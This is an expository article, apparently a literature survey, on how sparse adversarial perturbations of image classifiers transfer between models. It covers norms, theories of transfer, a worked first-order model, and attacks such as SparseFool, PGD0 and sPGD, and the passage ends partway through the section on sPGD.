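# Transferability of Sparse Adversarial Attacks Across Models and Tasks

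## Sparse adversarial examples and the question of transfer

A sparse adversarial attack changes a small share of the pixels in a picture so that an image classifier mislabels it, though a person would still identify its content correctly. Researchers compute these changes to fool one classifier, and they usually succeed. If the same changes also fool a second classifier that wasn't used to compute them, the attack transfers. Researchers had studied transfer for years in attacks that alter every pixel slightly, but the first paper devoted to the transfer of sparse attacks dates from 2021.

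### How a classifier reads an image

A classifier receives a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three values for red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. Most experiments on sparse transfer use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and feed each photograph to the classifier at 224 × 224 pixels.

A convolutional network passes small filters, for example 3 × 3 pixels in size, over this grid. At each position, it multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. It uses the same weights everywhere, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to the same edge anywhere else. The sums form a new grid, on which the next layer runs its own filters, and after many layers each number depends on a large part of the image. Changing a single pixel alters only the few sums computed from it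 in the first layer, but the effect spreads over a wider area with each later layer.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, commonly 16 × 16 pixels each, which makes 196 patches for a 224 × 224 image. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and then, in every layer, updates each list with a weighted mix of all the lists. The weights depend on what the patches contain, so the first layer can already combine opposite corners of the image. A changed pixel in one patch can therefore affect all the others after one layer.

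In both designs, the last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which serve as probabilities, and the class with the largest probability becomes the predicted label. A loss measures how badly the prediction fits the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

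Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The attack's main tool is the input gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with a slight increase in each colour value in the image. One backward pass through the network computes all these rates.

### Adversarial examples and their size

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model errs, although a person would still judge it correctly. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, give nearly the same definition, and they call the difference between the altered input and the original the perturbation. With the letter δ for the perturbation, the altered image is x + δ. The simplest attack that uses the input gradient, the fast gradient sign method, takes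 a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y))$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓL the input gradient. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every colour value moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The perturbation is dense because it changes almost the whole image.

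Researchers measure the size of a perturbation in four ways. If a grey image of four pixels changes from (120, 60, 200, 90) to (120, 63, 200, 86), the perturbation is (0, 3, 0, −4). The ℓ0 measure counts the changed entries, which gives 2. The ℓ1 measure adds up the sizes of the changes, 3 + 4 = 7. The ℓ2 measure is the straight-line distance, √(9 + 16) = 5, and ℓ∞ is the largest single change, 4. These measures can rank perturbations differently.

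| Perturbation δ | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 0, −4) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (2, −2, 2, −2) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| (0, 0, −100, 0) | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The third perturbation is smallest under ℓ0, the first is smallest under ℓ1, and the second is smallest under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built separate attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and acknowledged that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) lists all four measures and argues for computing them on integer pixel values.

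### The sparse attack as a search problem

A sparse attack looks for the perturbation with the fewest changed pixels that still produces a wrong label:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y, \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad 0 \le x+\delta \le 255$$

The term f(x + δ)_c is the logit for class c, so the first condition requires that some class other than y has the highest logit. The second condition is the amplitude cap, which limits how much the attack may change any one colour value; a common limit is 10 on the scale of 0 to 255. He, Wang and colleagues (2021) formulate the problem using these two conditions in *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*.

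The third condition keeps every value within the valid range for an image. Dense attacks can nearly ignore it, since small changes seldom leave the range. It matters a great deal for sparse attacks, which make large changes to few pixels. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) reports that clipping the output of one sparse method to the valid range reduced its success rate from almost 100% to 13%.

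Many attacks solve the related problem of maximizing the loss while changing at most k pixels, where k is fixed in advance.

In either version, the attack has to determine which pixels to change and by how much. He and colleagues therefore write the perturbation as a product, δ = r ⊙ m. The mask m is one at every position that changes and zero elsewhere, r contains the amounts, and ⊙ multiplies them position by position. The positions where m is one form the support of the perturbation.

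Choosing the mask is a combinatorial problem, whereas choosing the amounts is a smooth one. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 positions, which make about 1.26 billion different pairs, and the number of ways to pick 502 positions has more than 1,200 digits. Ranking the pixels one at a time is unreliable, because a pixel that has little effect alone may have a large effect together with others. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) describes the search for the minimum as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly as the problem grows.

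Ordinary gradient steps fail here for two reasons. The first is that ℓ0, the number of changed pixels, is flat almost everywhere and so gives no slope to follow. If the change to a pixel shrinks from 3 to 2.9, ℓ0 stays the same. It drops by one only when the change reaches exactly zero.

The second reason is that the permitted set is non-convex, meaning that a point between two permitted points may not be permitted. With a budget of one pixel, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 0) are both permitted, but the point halfway between them, (2, 2, 0, 0), changes two pixels. The standard multi-step attack, projected gradient descent, takes a gradient step and then returns to the nearest permitted point, which works well for the convex sets that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ define. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, report that under an ℓ0 budget the same procedure very often gets stuck at a local maximum, where no small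 step raises the loss although a better set of pixels exists elsewhere.

Practical attacks get round this by using a substitute for the count. Some minimise ℓ1, which does have a slope, or a smooth curve that approximates the count. Others let the mask take fractional values and round them at the end. None of these is an exact match. Zhong and Liu point out that a limit on ℓ1 does not guarantee a sparse result, since the same total can come from a few large changes or very many tiny ones.

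### Percentages, pixels and colour values

Papers mostly report density, the share of an image's pixels that the attack changes. At 224 × 224 pixels, a density of 1% is about 502 pixels and 10% is about 5,018. Some networks take larger inputs. For example, He and colleagues use 299 × 299 pixels for the convolutional network Inception-v3, where 10% is about 8,940 pixels. Many papers, including *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026), use "sparsity" for this figure, so a "sparsity of 10%" in a results table means that the attack changed a tenth of the pixels.

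The percentage of pixels an attack changes means little unless the amplitude cap is also reported. In one comparison, He and colleagues changed 0.46% of the pixels with no cap and 14.47% with a cap of 10.

Papers also differ in what they count. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, and so do Carlini and Wagner, Zhong and Liu, and Song and Jung. Cinà and colleagues count each changed colour value separately. A 32 × 32 image from CIFAR-10 therefore has 1,024 places to change under the first convention and 3,072 under the second. In a 224 × 224 image, which has 150,528 colour values, an attack that alters only the red value of 502 pixels changes 1% of the pixels but a third of 1% of the colour values. If it alters all three values of those pixels, it changes 1% by either count. The same ℓ0 of 500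 may therefore represent a much smaller change in one paper than in another.

An attack can meet a pixel budget on average and still exceed it on individual images. If an attack changes 4% of the pixels in one image and 16% in another, its average density is 10%, but the second image breaks a per-image limit of 10%. Song and Jung note that an average lets an attack change more pixels in difficult images, and they regard the strict per-image limit as closer to practical threats.

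### Why evaluators test with few pixels

Evaluators use sparse attacks to test how robust a classifier is when an adversary can change only a few parts of the input. Cinà and colleagues argue that these tests can reveal weaknesses that the more common ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks do not cover. They also warn that if a sparse attack searches poorly, it finds few adversarial examples, and the evaluator overestimates the model's robustness.

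Sparse perturbations have several proposed physical counterparts. Croce and Hein mention failed pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator and dirt on a windshield. Zhong and Liu name broken pixels in LED screens and stickers on road signs, and Modas and colleagues imagine raindrops that reflect the sun on a stop sign. Croce and Hein consider dense ℓ∞ attacks less realistic because nothing in ordinary life changes every pixel of an image slightly.

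These comparisons are loose. A sticker covers one connected area in strong colours, whereas most of the attacks scatter their changes across the image, and under a cap of 10 each change is faint. Zhong and Liu therefore treat stickers and patches as a separate, structured form of sparsity. Raindrops and dead pixels do not land where an optimiser would put them. The cap is also meant to keep the changes hard to see. Croce and Hein show an uncapped attack that altered only 0.04% of an image's pixels but left marks anyone would notice.

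### Access, goals and levels of transfer

In the white-box setting, an attacker has full access to a model, including its weights and gradients. Attacks that compute gradients need this access. In the black-box setting the attacker lacks it, but the term covers two situations. In one, the attacker sends inputs, called queries, to the model and reads its scores or labels. *Sparse-RS* (2020) describes a sparse attack of this kind, which needs no other model. Zhong and Liu say that black-box sparse attacks usually take thousands of queries per adversarial example.

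In the other situation, pure transfer, the attacker computes the perturbation on a source model they can fully access, then applies it to a target model that was not used to compute it. The source success rate is the share of test images on which the perturbation fools the source model, and the transfer rate is the same share for the target model. Song and Jung count only images that the model under test classifies correctly before the attack. For example, if a target classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 180 of those, the transfer rate is 20%. An evaluator who counted every wrong answer across all 1,000 images could report 28%.

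Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack is meant to cause any wrong label, while a targeted attack is meant to cause one chosen label, for example to pass off one person's face as another's. "Target" here refers to the chosen class, not the target model. Targeted attacks are harder. Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, but a universal perturbation is one fixed pattern for all images. A generator is a network trained on many images to output a perturbation for a new image in one forward pass.

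Transfer determines how much safety a model gains from keeping its weights secret, because attackers can train a substitute model, craft adversarial examples against it, and try them on the original. Carlini and Wagner concluded that anyone who proposes a defence should show that adversarial examples from an undefended model do not work on the defended one.

In *Adversarial Examples*, a review of the field, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) sorted transfer into three levels of increasing difficulty. At the first level, the source and target models share an architecture but differ in their training data. At the second, the architectures differ but the task is the same. At the third, the tasks differ, as when an attack moves from object detection, which draws boxes around things in a picture, to semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. Yuan and colleagues knew of no solution at the third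 level. Their review covers work up to November 2017, before vision transformers existed, so its second level meant transfer between fairly similar networks. Transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer also belongs at that level, though the two architectures differ more.

The question of transfer came up late for sparse attacks. In 2018, Modas and colleagues examined how their perturbations transfer, as part of a paper about computing sparse perturbations quickly. In 2021, He and colleagues made transfer their main subject. They observed that adversarial examples with an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit can transfer well between architectures, but wrote that how far ℓ0 examples do was "still unknown". Their experiments stayed at the second level, with four convolutional networks. In 2026, Song and Jung computed perturbations on ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and tested them on five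 other convolutional networks and five transformers.

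## Why adversarial examples transfer, and what sparsity changes

Experiments since 2013 have shown that dense perturbations often transfer. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which have different implications for an attack that may change only 1% of the pixels.

### The early experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were the first to examine transfer. They worked mainly with MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that made a network misclassify an image. To test whether such perturbations depended entirely on accidents of that network's training, they split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained small networks on each. They then perturbed test images to fool one network and gave them to the others. A network with a different architecture,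 trained on the same half, misclassified 26.2% of them, and a network with the same architecture, trained on the other half, misclassified 5.9%. Random noise of about the same size produced errors on 2% to 3% of images, close to the networks' ordinary error rate.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the first explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave much like linear functions of their input, so many tiny changes in the right directions add up. They thought this linearity also explained why adversarial examples transfer across architectures and training sets.

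*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) extended the tests beyond neural networks. It compared neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours, which labels an image by the most similar training images. For each technique, the researchers trained five models on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST images. Adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models at rates above 94%, and between neural networks at 49% or more. Across techniques, the rates varied widely. Decision trees misclassified 47% to 89% of the examples, depending on the technique used to compute them, and the neural network misclassified 0.8% to 38%. These ranges are hard to interpret because the perturbations computed on decision trees were about a tenth the size of the others. The researchers also attacked classifiers hosted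 by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to train a substitute model. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96% of the resulting adversarial examples, and Google's misclassified 89%.

MNIST is an easy dataset with ten classes. Liu, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), using five convolutional networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. All five networks correctly classified the 100 images used. They measured each perturbation by its root-mean-square size, a typical change per colour value on a 0–255 scale.

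| Perturbation | Root-mean-square size | Result on a network not used to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, one source, small | 1.2–1.6 | wrong label on 0–16% of images |
| Untargeted, one source, large | 22.5–23.8 | wrong label on 61–95% |
| Untargeted, four sources together | 17.2–17.8 | wrong label on 94–100% |
| Targeted, one source | 22.9–23.6 | chosen label on 0–4% |
| Targeted, four sources together | 29.7–31.1 | chosen label on 11–46% |
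| Random noise | 23.6 | wrong label on 14–33% |

Untargeted attacks transferred well when the perturbations were large, but random noise of that size also caused many errors. Targeted attacks almost never transferred from a single source network. To improve on this, Liu and colleagues attacked an ensemble of four networks by averaging their output probabilities and computing one perturbation against the average. The resulting images also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know. By their subjective count, Clarifai gave 76% of the targeted ensemble images labels unrelated to the true content, and 18% labels close to the target.

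### Minimum-size attacks seldom transfer

The first two rows of the table come from the same attack with different step sizes. Both versions fooled the source network on every image, but the small perturbations rarely fooled another network. Szegedy and colleagues had also found that larger perturbations transferred better. When they enlarged their minimum-size perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the error of the network trained on the other half of the data rose from 5.9% to 43%. Random noise of the larger size caused errors on fewer than 3% of images.

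Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found an even sharper contrast in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. One of their attacks, which searched only the small region around an image where the network is exactly linear, fooled the source model on 93% of MNIST inputs. Only 17% of its perturbations transferred, compared with 95% of those from a single fast gradient step.

An attack that makes the smallest change needed to fool the source model stops just past that model's decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. If the target model's boundary lies slightly further out, the target still classifies the image correctly. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) therefore recommends maximum-confidence attacks, which use the whole perturbation budget to push the image as far into the wrong class as possible.

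This matters for sparse attacks because many of them look for the fewest pixels that fool the source, and so stop at its boundary too. Their perturbations are also small overall. If an attack changes 1% of the colour values by 10 each, the root-mean-square size is 10 × √0.01 = 1. At 10% it is about 3.2. The dense perturbations of Liu and colleagues barely transferred at sizes above 1, and the sizes at which they transferred well were far above 3.2. Sparse attacks place their changes differently, so this comparison doesn't settle how well they transfer, but it shows how small the usual cap keeps their perturbations.

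### Aligned gradients

Demontis and colleagues derived a formula for transfer by treating the target's loss as linear near the image. The loss then rises by the product of the perturbation and the target's input gradient, summed over all colour values. If the attacker moves a distance ε along the source's gradient, the rise is

$$\Delta L_t \approx \delta^\top \nabla_x L_t = \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x L_t\|_2 \, \cos\theta$$

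where L_t is the target's loss and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A cosine of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles. Transfer should therefore improve when the target has large gradients and when the gradients of the two models align.

They tested this on several tasks, including telling handwritten eights from nines. In that task, the source and target models learned from separate sets of 5,900 digits, and each learning method had a simple and a complex version. Within each method, the simpler model had smaller input gradients and resisted direct attacks better. Across all the tasks, attacks transferred better when the source's gradients aligned more closely with the target's.

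Liu and colleagues measured average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of two networks on ImageNet. They described the gradients as almost orthogonal, which seems to contradict this account, but a cosine of 0.02 is not negligible in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in that space has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, so 0.02 is nearly eight times the typical chance value.

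Even so, the formula predicts too little transfer. If the two networks have gradients of equal size and a cosine of 0.02, the target's loss rises only 2% as much as the source's, and the attacker would need a perturbation 50 times larger to raise it equally. Liu and colleagues took a single step along the source's gradient, with a root-mean-square size of about 23.5, and the other networks misclassified 75% to 93% of the images. That step was only about 15 to 20 times larger than their small perturbations, which fooled every source. Alignment at the original image helps to rank sources, but it can't explain the transfer rates of large steps.

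### Shared boundaries and shared features

Another explanation is that different models' decision boundaries lie close together. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far an MNIST image had to move before each of two models changed its prediction. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either one, whether the image moved in an adversarial direction, a random direction or toward an image from another class. An attack that slightly overshoots the source model's boundary will therefore usually cross the target model's as well.

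They also counted the independent attack directions that two models share. For two fully connected networks, they found about 44 mutually perpendicular perturbations per image that fooled the source, and about 25 of these also fooled the target. For two convolutional networks, about 15 fooled the source, and 2 of those also fooled the target.

Liu and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries of their ImageNet networks for one image on a plane through its pixel space. These boundaries lined up well too, even though the networks' gradients were nearly perpendicular. When two of the networks misclassified the same adversarial image, they agreed on the wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases. A few labels, such as "jigsaw puzzle", accounted for many of the errors, but a rough calculation from their frequencies suggests that this would produce a match only about 2% of the time.

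Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain why separately trained models would have so much in common. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after an adversary has made the worst permitted change:

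$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of permitted perturbations. A useful but non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary images, but an adversary can reverse it with a small change. Because training optimizes only for accuracy, models learn such features, and two models trained on similar data are likely to learn similar ones.

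Their main experiment supports this. They took a training image of one class, say a dog, and added a small perturbation that made a standard network classify it as another, say a cat. They then labelled the image "cat", although it still looked like a dog to a person. They did this for the whole training set and trained a new network on the result. The new network classified unaltered test images with good accuracy. It could only have learned to do this from the perturbations, so they must have contained patterns that distinguish real cats from real dogs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* extends this result.

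 This follow-up, published in 2021, argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones.

Different models often use the same features, but not always. Tramèr and colleagues built a counterexample by altering two central pixels in images of threes and sevens so that the product of the pixels' values revealed the digit. A quadratic model can use this cue, but a linear model can't. Both models remained vulnerable to adversarial examples, but neither model's examples fooled the other. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't exploit non-robust features.

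Under their definition, whether a feature is non-robust depends on the permitted set Δ(x). A faint texture spread over the whole image may be easy to reverse with a dense perturbation but impossible to reverse by changing 1% of the pixels by 10. A sparse attack has to use features that depend heavily on a few pixels, and two networks could differ in those features even if they share the spread-out ones.

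### Overfitting to the source and flat regions

A perturbation can also overfit by exploiting peculiarities of the source model that no other model has. Demontis and colleagues measured how much a source model's loss on a given image varies when the model is retrained on different samples of the same data. If the loss varies a lot, the attack may find a maximum that exists only in that one trained model. The loss of simpler models varies less, and attacks made on them usually transferred better.

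The results of Szegedy and colleagues fit this pattern but can't confirm it. Perturbations computed on their most strongly simplified linear classifier fooled small neural networks about 47% of the time, far more often than perturbations from other sources. But the linear classifier's perturbations were also more than twice as large as those computed on the neural networks, so size may explain the difference.

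Ensembles provide better evidence. Liu and colleagues got higher transfer rates from smaller perturbations when they attacked four source models at once, as one would expect if a peculiarity of one network seldom fools the other three. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that randomly resize or shift the image during the attack, also to keep it from relying on one network's peculiarities. These changes can raise transfer considerably with little loss of success on the source model.

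A closely related explanation is that adversarial images transfer better from flat regions of the loss. If the loss stays high in a wide area around the image, a target with slightly shifted boundaries will probably make errors there too, whereas a narrow peak may have no counterpart in the target. Liu and colleagues found a small hole in the area where VGG-16 gave the correct label. The other four networks had no hole there, so an adversarial image inside it would fool only VGG-16. The evidence for this explanation is thinner, because that example comes from a single image and the variance that Demontis and colleagues measured is not the same as flatness.

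An attack can transfer only if the models have something in common, and shared features and nearby boundaries fit the evidence best. Overfitting and narrow peaks explain only why some attacks fail to transfer, and overfitting appears to be the main reason.

### Adversarially trained targets and transformers

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. The main explanations for transfer all imply that fewer attacks from ordinary models should transfer to an adversarially trained target, because it relies less on non-robust features and tends to have smaller input gradients. Gu and colleagues also report that different networks base their decisions on different regions of an image, especially if they are adversarially trained. This is a particular problem for sparse attacks, which choose their pixels using the source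 model.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST. The average gap between the two models' boundaries in the adversarial direction was 0.32 with an ordinary target and 0.63 with an adversarially trained one. The source's boundary was 1.64 away on average, so fooling both the source and the adversarially trained target took an average perturbation of about 2.27. Adversarial training made transfer harder, but their attack still transferred because it used a perturbation of 5. A minimum-size attack would have stopped at about 1.64, typically short of the target's boundary.

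None of these experiments with dense attacks included vision transformers, but the explanations suggest that some perturbations should transfer to them, because a transformer trained on ImageNet can learn many of the same useful patterns as a convolutional network. However, a transformer mixes distant patches from the start, so its gradients are less likely to match those of a convolutional network pixel by pixel. Dense attacks can tolerate some mismatch because they change thousands of other pixels.

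A company that wants to know its exposure to transferred attacks can't test every possible source model. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, suggest testing a few, some similar to the target and some dissimilar, and estimating the overall risk by regression. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment, which feeds the same images to two networks and compares which images each network represents as alike. The score runs from 0 to 1. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, so they propose thresholds of about 0.55 for similar models and 0.35 for dissimilar ones. These thresholds may not suit transformers, and the paper reports no experiments testing the method. The score also compares responses to whole images, so two networks could have a high score while depending on different individual pixels.

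Any such estimate also depends on which examples the evaluator counts. Gu and colleagues define the fooling rate as a share of the examples that already fooled the source, and Tramèr and colleagues count in a similar way. Suppose an attack fools the source on 80 of 100 images and the target on 40 of those 80. The fooling rate is 50% by this definition, but those 40 images are only 40% of the test set. The two figures nearly coincide for strong dense attacks, which fool the source almost every time, but they can differ a lot when the pixel budget is tight.

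### A worked example of the cost of sparsity

A simple first-order model can illustrate what an attack loses by changing fewer values. Its gradients are invented, so the result is not an experimental finding.

Suppose an image has 150,528 colour values, and the source and target gradients at each value are drawn from standard normal distributions with a correlation of 0.02 between the two models, in line with the cosines that Liu and colleagues measured. The attack moves each chosen value by ε in the direction of the source gradient's sign. Where the source gradient is g, the target gradient averages 0.02g, so the move raises the target's loss by 0.02|g|ε on average.

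Over all 150,528 values, |g| averages about 0.80, so the expected rise is 150,528 × 0.02 × 0.80 × ε, or about 2,402ε using the unrounded average. Among the 1% of values with the largest source gradients, |g| averages about 2.89, so the expected rise is 1,505 × 0.02 × 2.89 × ε, or about 87ε. The rest of the target's gradient is random with respect to the attack, so it adds noise with a standard deviation of about √k × ε when the attack changes k values.

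| Values changed | Expected rise in target loss | Rise divided by its standard deviation | Amplitude needed for the same expected rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,402ε | 6.2 | 1× |
| 10% with the largest source gradients | 621ε | 5.1 | 3.9× |
| 1% with the largest source gradients | 87ε | 2.2 | 28× |
| Random 1% | 24ε | 0.6 | 100× |

Choosing the positions well makes the sparse attack more than three times as effective as choosing them at random, but it still needs roughly 28 times the amplitude of the dense attack. To match a dense attack that changes every value by 10, it would have to change each chosen value by about 276, which is more than the range from 0 to 255 allows. At a density of 10%, it needs only about 4 times the amplitude.

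A larger amplitude doesn't make the result more reliable, because it increases the expected rise and the noise by the same factor. With the top 1%, the target's loss goes up on about 99 images in 100, though often by too little to change the label. If the correlation were 0.01, as it might be for a less similar target, the ratio of expected rise to noise would drop to 1.1 and the loss would fall on about one image in eight. The dense attack would still have a ratio of 3.1.

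The source's loss rises by about 120,000ε under the dense attack and 4,350ε under the top-1% attack. In both cases, the target's loss rises by 2% as much. In this model, then, sparsity reduces the total damage that transfers and makes it less certain, but doesn't reduce the share that transfers.

The model fails for sparse attacks because they need large steps, over which the loss isn't linear. Attacks can also transfer between real networks far better than the networks' gradients at the original image would suggest, as the single-step results on ImageNet showed.

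Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, as Gu and colleagues note, whereas the model treats every value as independent. If the gradients varied together in groups of nine values, the dense attack's ratio would fall from 6.2 to about 2.1. The ratio would fall much less for widely scattered changes, so the model probably overstates how much sparsity reduces reliability.

Another assumption of the model is that the two networks agree equally well at every position. But the positions with the largest source gradients might lie on parts of the object that every network uses, or they might reflect quirks of the source network. Which of these is true matters much more for a sparse attack than for a dense one.

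An experiment by Tramèr and colleagues gives some reason to expect the former. They used DREBIN, a collection of Android apps that a classifier must label as malware or harmless, each described by 1,000 yes-or-no features. They looked for separate groups of at most 10 features that would change the classifier's answer when flipped. On average, they found 42 such groups per app, 22 of which also fooled a second network. Flipping 10 random features had no such effect. However, the features had been preselected for their importance to classification, and flipping one changes it completely, whereas an image attack with a cap of 10 can move a colour value by only about 4% of its range.

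## Gradient-based sparse attacks on single images and how far they transfer

Most white-box sparse attacks compute a new perturbation for every image from the gradients of one source model. They differ in how they choose the pixels, how much they change each one, and when they stop.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary

JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, tries to make the model predict a chosen wrong class. For each pixel, it computes how fast that class's output would rise if the pixel became brighter, and how fast the outputs of the other classes would fall. The pixel's score is the product of the two rates, or zero if either has the wrong sign. JSMA pushes the highest-scoring pixels to the end of the valid range, recomputes the scores on the altered image and repeats until the label changes. When Croce and Hein ran it on CIFAR-10, it changed an average of 54.5 of the 1,024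 pixels, compared with 16.1 for SparseFool.

GreedyFool also uses the gradient to decide the order in which it adds pixels, and it favours places where a change is hard to see. Once the source model misclassifies the image, GreedyFool removes the changes that aren't needed for the error. This makes the perturbation sparser but probably harms transfer, since fooling another network may require some of the removed changes.

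SparseFool, by Modas and colleagues, minimises the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation instead of the number of changed pixels. It finds a nearby point on the source model's decision boundary and treats the boundary as flat there, which works because boundaries usually curve little near natural images. The smallest ℓ1 step to a flat boundary changes the colour value that matters most, and changes the next one only if the first reaches its limit. If the label still hasn't changed, SparseFool repeats the procedure from the new point. The setting λ makes it aim further past the boundary, which changes more pixels.

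This also shows why an amplitude cap makes sparse attacks less sparse. Suppose three values raise the wrong class's lead by 4, 2 and 1 per unit of change, and the attack needs a rise of 20. Without a cap, it can change the first value by 5 and leave the others alone. With a cap of 3, the first value contributes 12 and the second 6, for a total of 18, so the attack has to change the third as well.

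σ-zero, by Cinà and colleagues, replaces the count with a smooth curve:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

Here σ is a small positive constant. If σ were 1, a change of 10 would add 0.99 to the sum, a change of 1 would add 0.5, and a change of 0.1 would add about 0.01. Gradient steps can reduce this sum while pushing the image towards a wrong label. After each step, σ-zero sets changes below a threshold to exactly zero. It raises the threshold while the attack succeeds and lowers it when the attack fails, so σ-zero also ends up near the source's boundary.

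### PGD0 and its projection

Croce and Hein adapted projected gradient descent to a budget of k pixels and called the result PGD0. Each iteration takes a step along the source's loss gradient, which can move every pixel, and then returns to the nearest image that differs from the original in at most k pixels. To find that image, PGD0 moves each pixel to the nearest value that the limits allow and ranks the pixels by their gain. For a grey image, the gain of pixel i is

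$$\phi_i = (y_i - x_i)^2 - (y_i - z_i)^2$$

where x is the original value, y the value after the gradient step and z the nearest allowed value. For a colour image, PGD0 adds up the gains of the three colour values. The k pixels with the largest gains take the value z, and all the others go back to x. The following invented example has five grey pixels and a budget of k = 2.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
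|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 60 | 250 | 90 | 30 |
| After the gradient step | 150 | 40 | 290 | 95 | 18 |
| Nearest allowed value, no cap | 150 | 40 | 255 | 95 | 18 |
| Gain, no cap | 900 | 400 | 375 | 25 | 144 |
| Nearest allowed value, cap of 10 | 130 | 50 | 255 | 95 | 20 |
| Gain, cap of 10 | 500 | 300 | 375 | 25 | 140 |

Without a cap, PGD0 keeps the changes to pixels 1 and 2 and returns (150, 40, 250, 90, 30). The step moved pixel 3 furthest, but that pixel was almost white and can rise by only 5. A cap of 10 reduces the gains of pixels 1 and 2, so pixel 3's gain now exceeds pixel 2's, and PGD0 returns (130, 60, 255, 90, 30). The cap therefore affects which pixels the attack chooses as well as how far it moves them.

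The example also shows how PGD0 can get stuck, since it tends to keep the pixels it chooses early. In the uncapped case, pixel 2 carries its change of 20 into the next iteration, while pixel 5 starts again from zero. Even if pixel 2 did not change any further, pixel 5 would have to change by more than 20 in a single step to replace it.

The attacker fixes the budget k in advance, and PGD0 raises the loss as far as it can within that budget instead of searching for the smallest perturbation.

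### sPGD and its two gradients

Zhong and Liu designed sPGD to avoid getting stuck in this way. It stores the amounts r and the mask m separately, and it keeps a score s for every pixel. The k pixels with the highest scores form the mask. Each iteration updates the amounts and the scores:

$$r \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(r + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(g_r)\big) \qquad\qquad s \leftarrow s + \beta\, \frac{g_s}{\|g_s\|_2}$$

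The step sizes are α and β, and clipping keeps the image valid. The attack computes g_s by multiplying the loss gradient at each pixel by the change stored for that pixel and by the slope of the sigmoid, which maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. A pixel's score rises if its stored change would raise the loss, even if the pixel is currently outside the mask.

The two versions of sPGD differ in g_r. The projected version multiplies the loss gradient by the mask, so only the selected pixels' amounts change. On a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 20 pixels, the other 1,004 stay the same. The unprojected version multiplies the gradient by the sigmoid of the scores. That factor is positive everywhere, and the update uses only the sign of g_r, so every pixel's amount moves by the full step α. When a pixel enters the mask late, its amount has already followed the gradient for many iterations.

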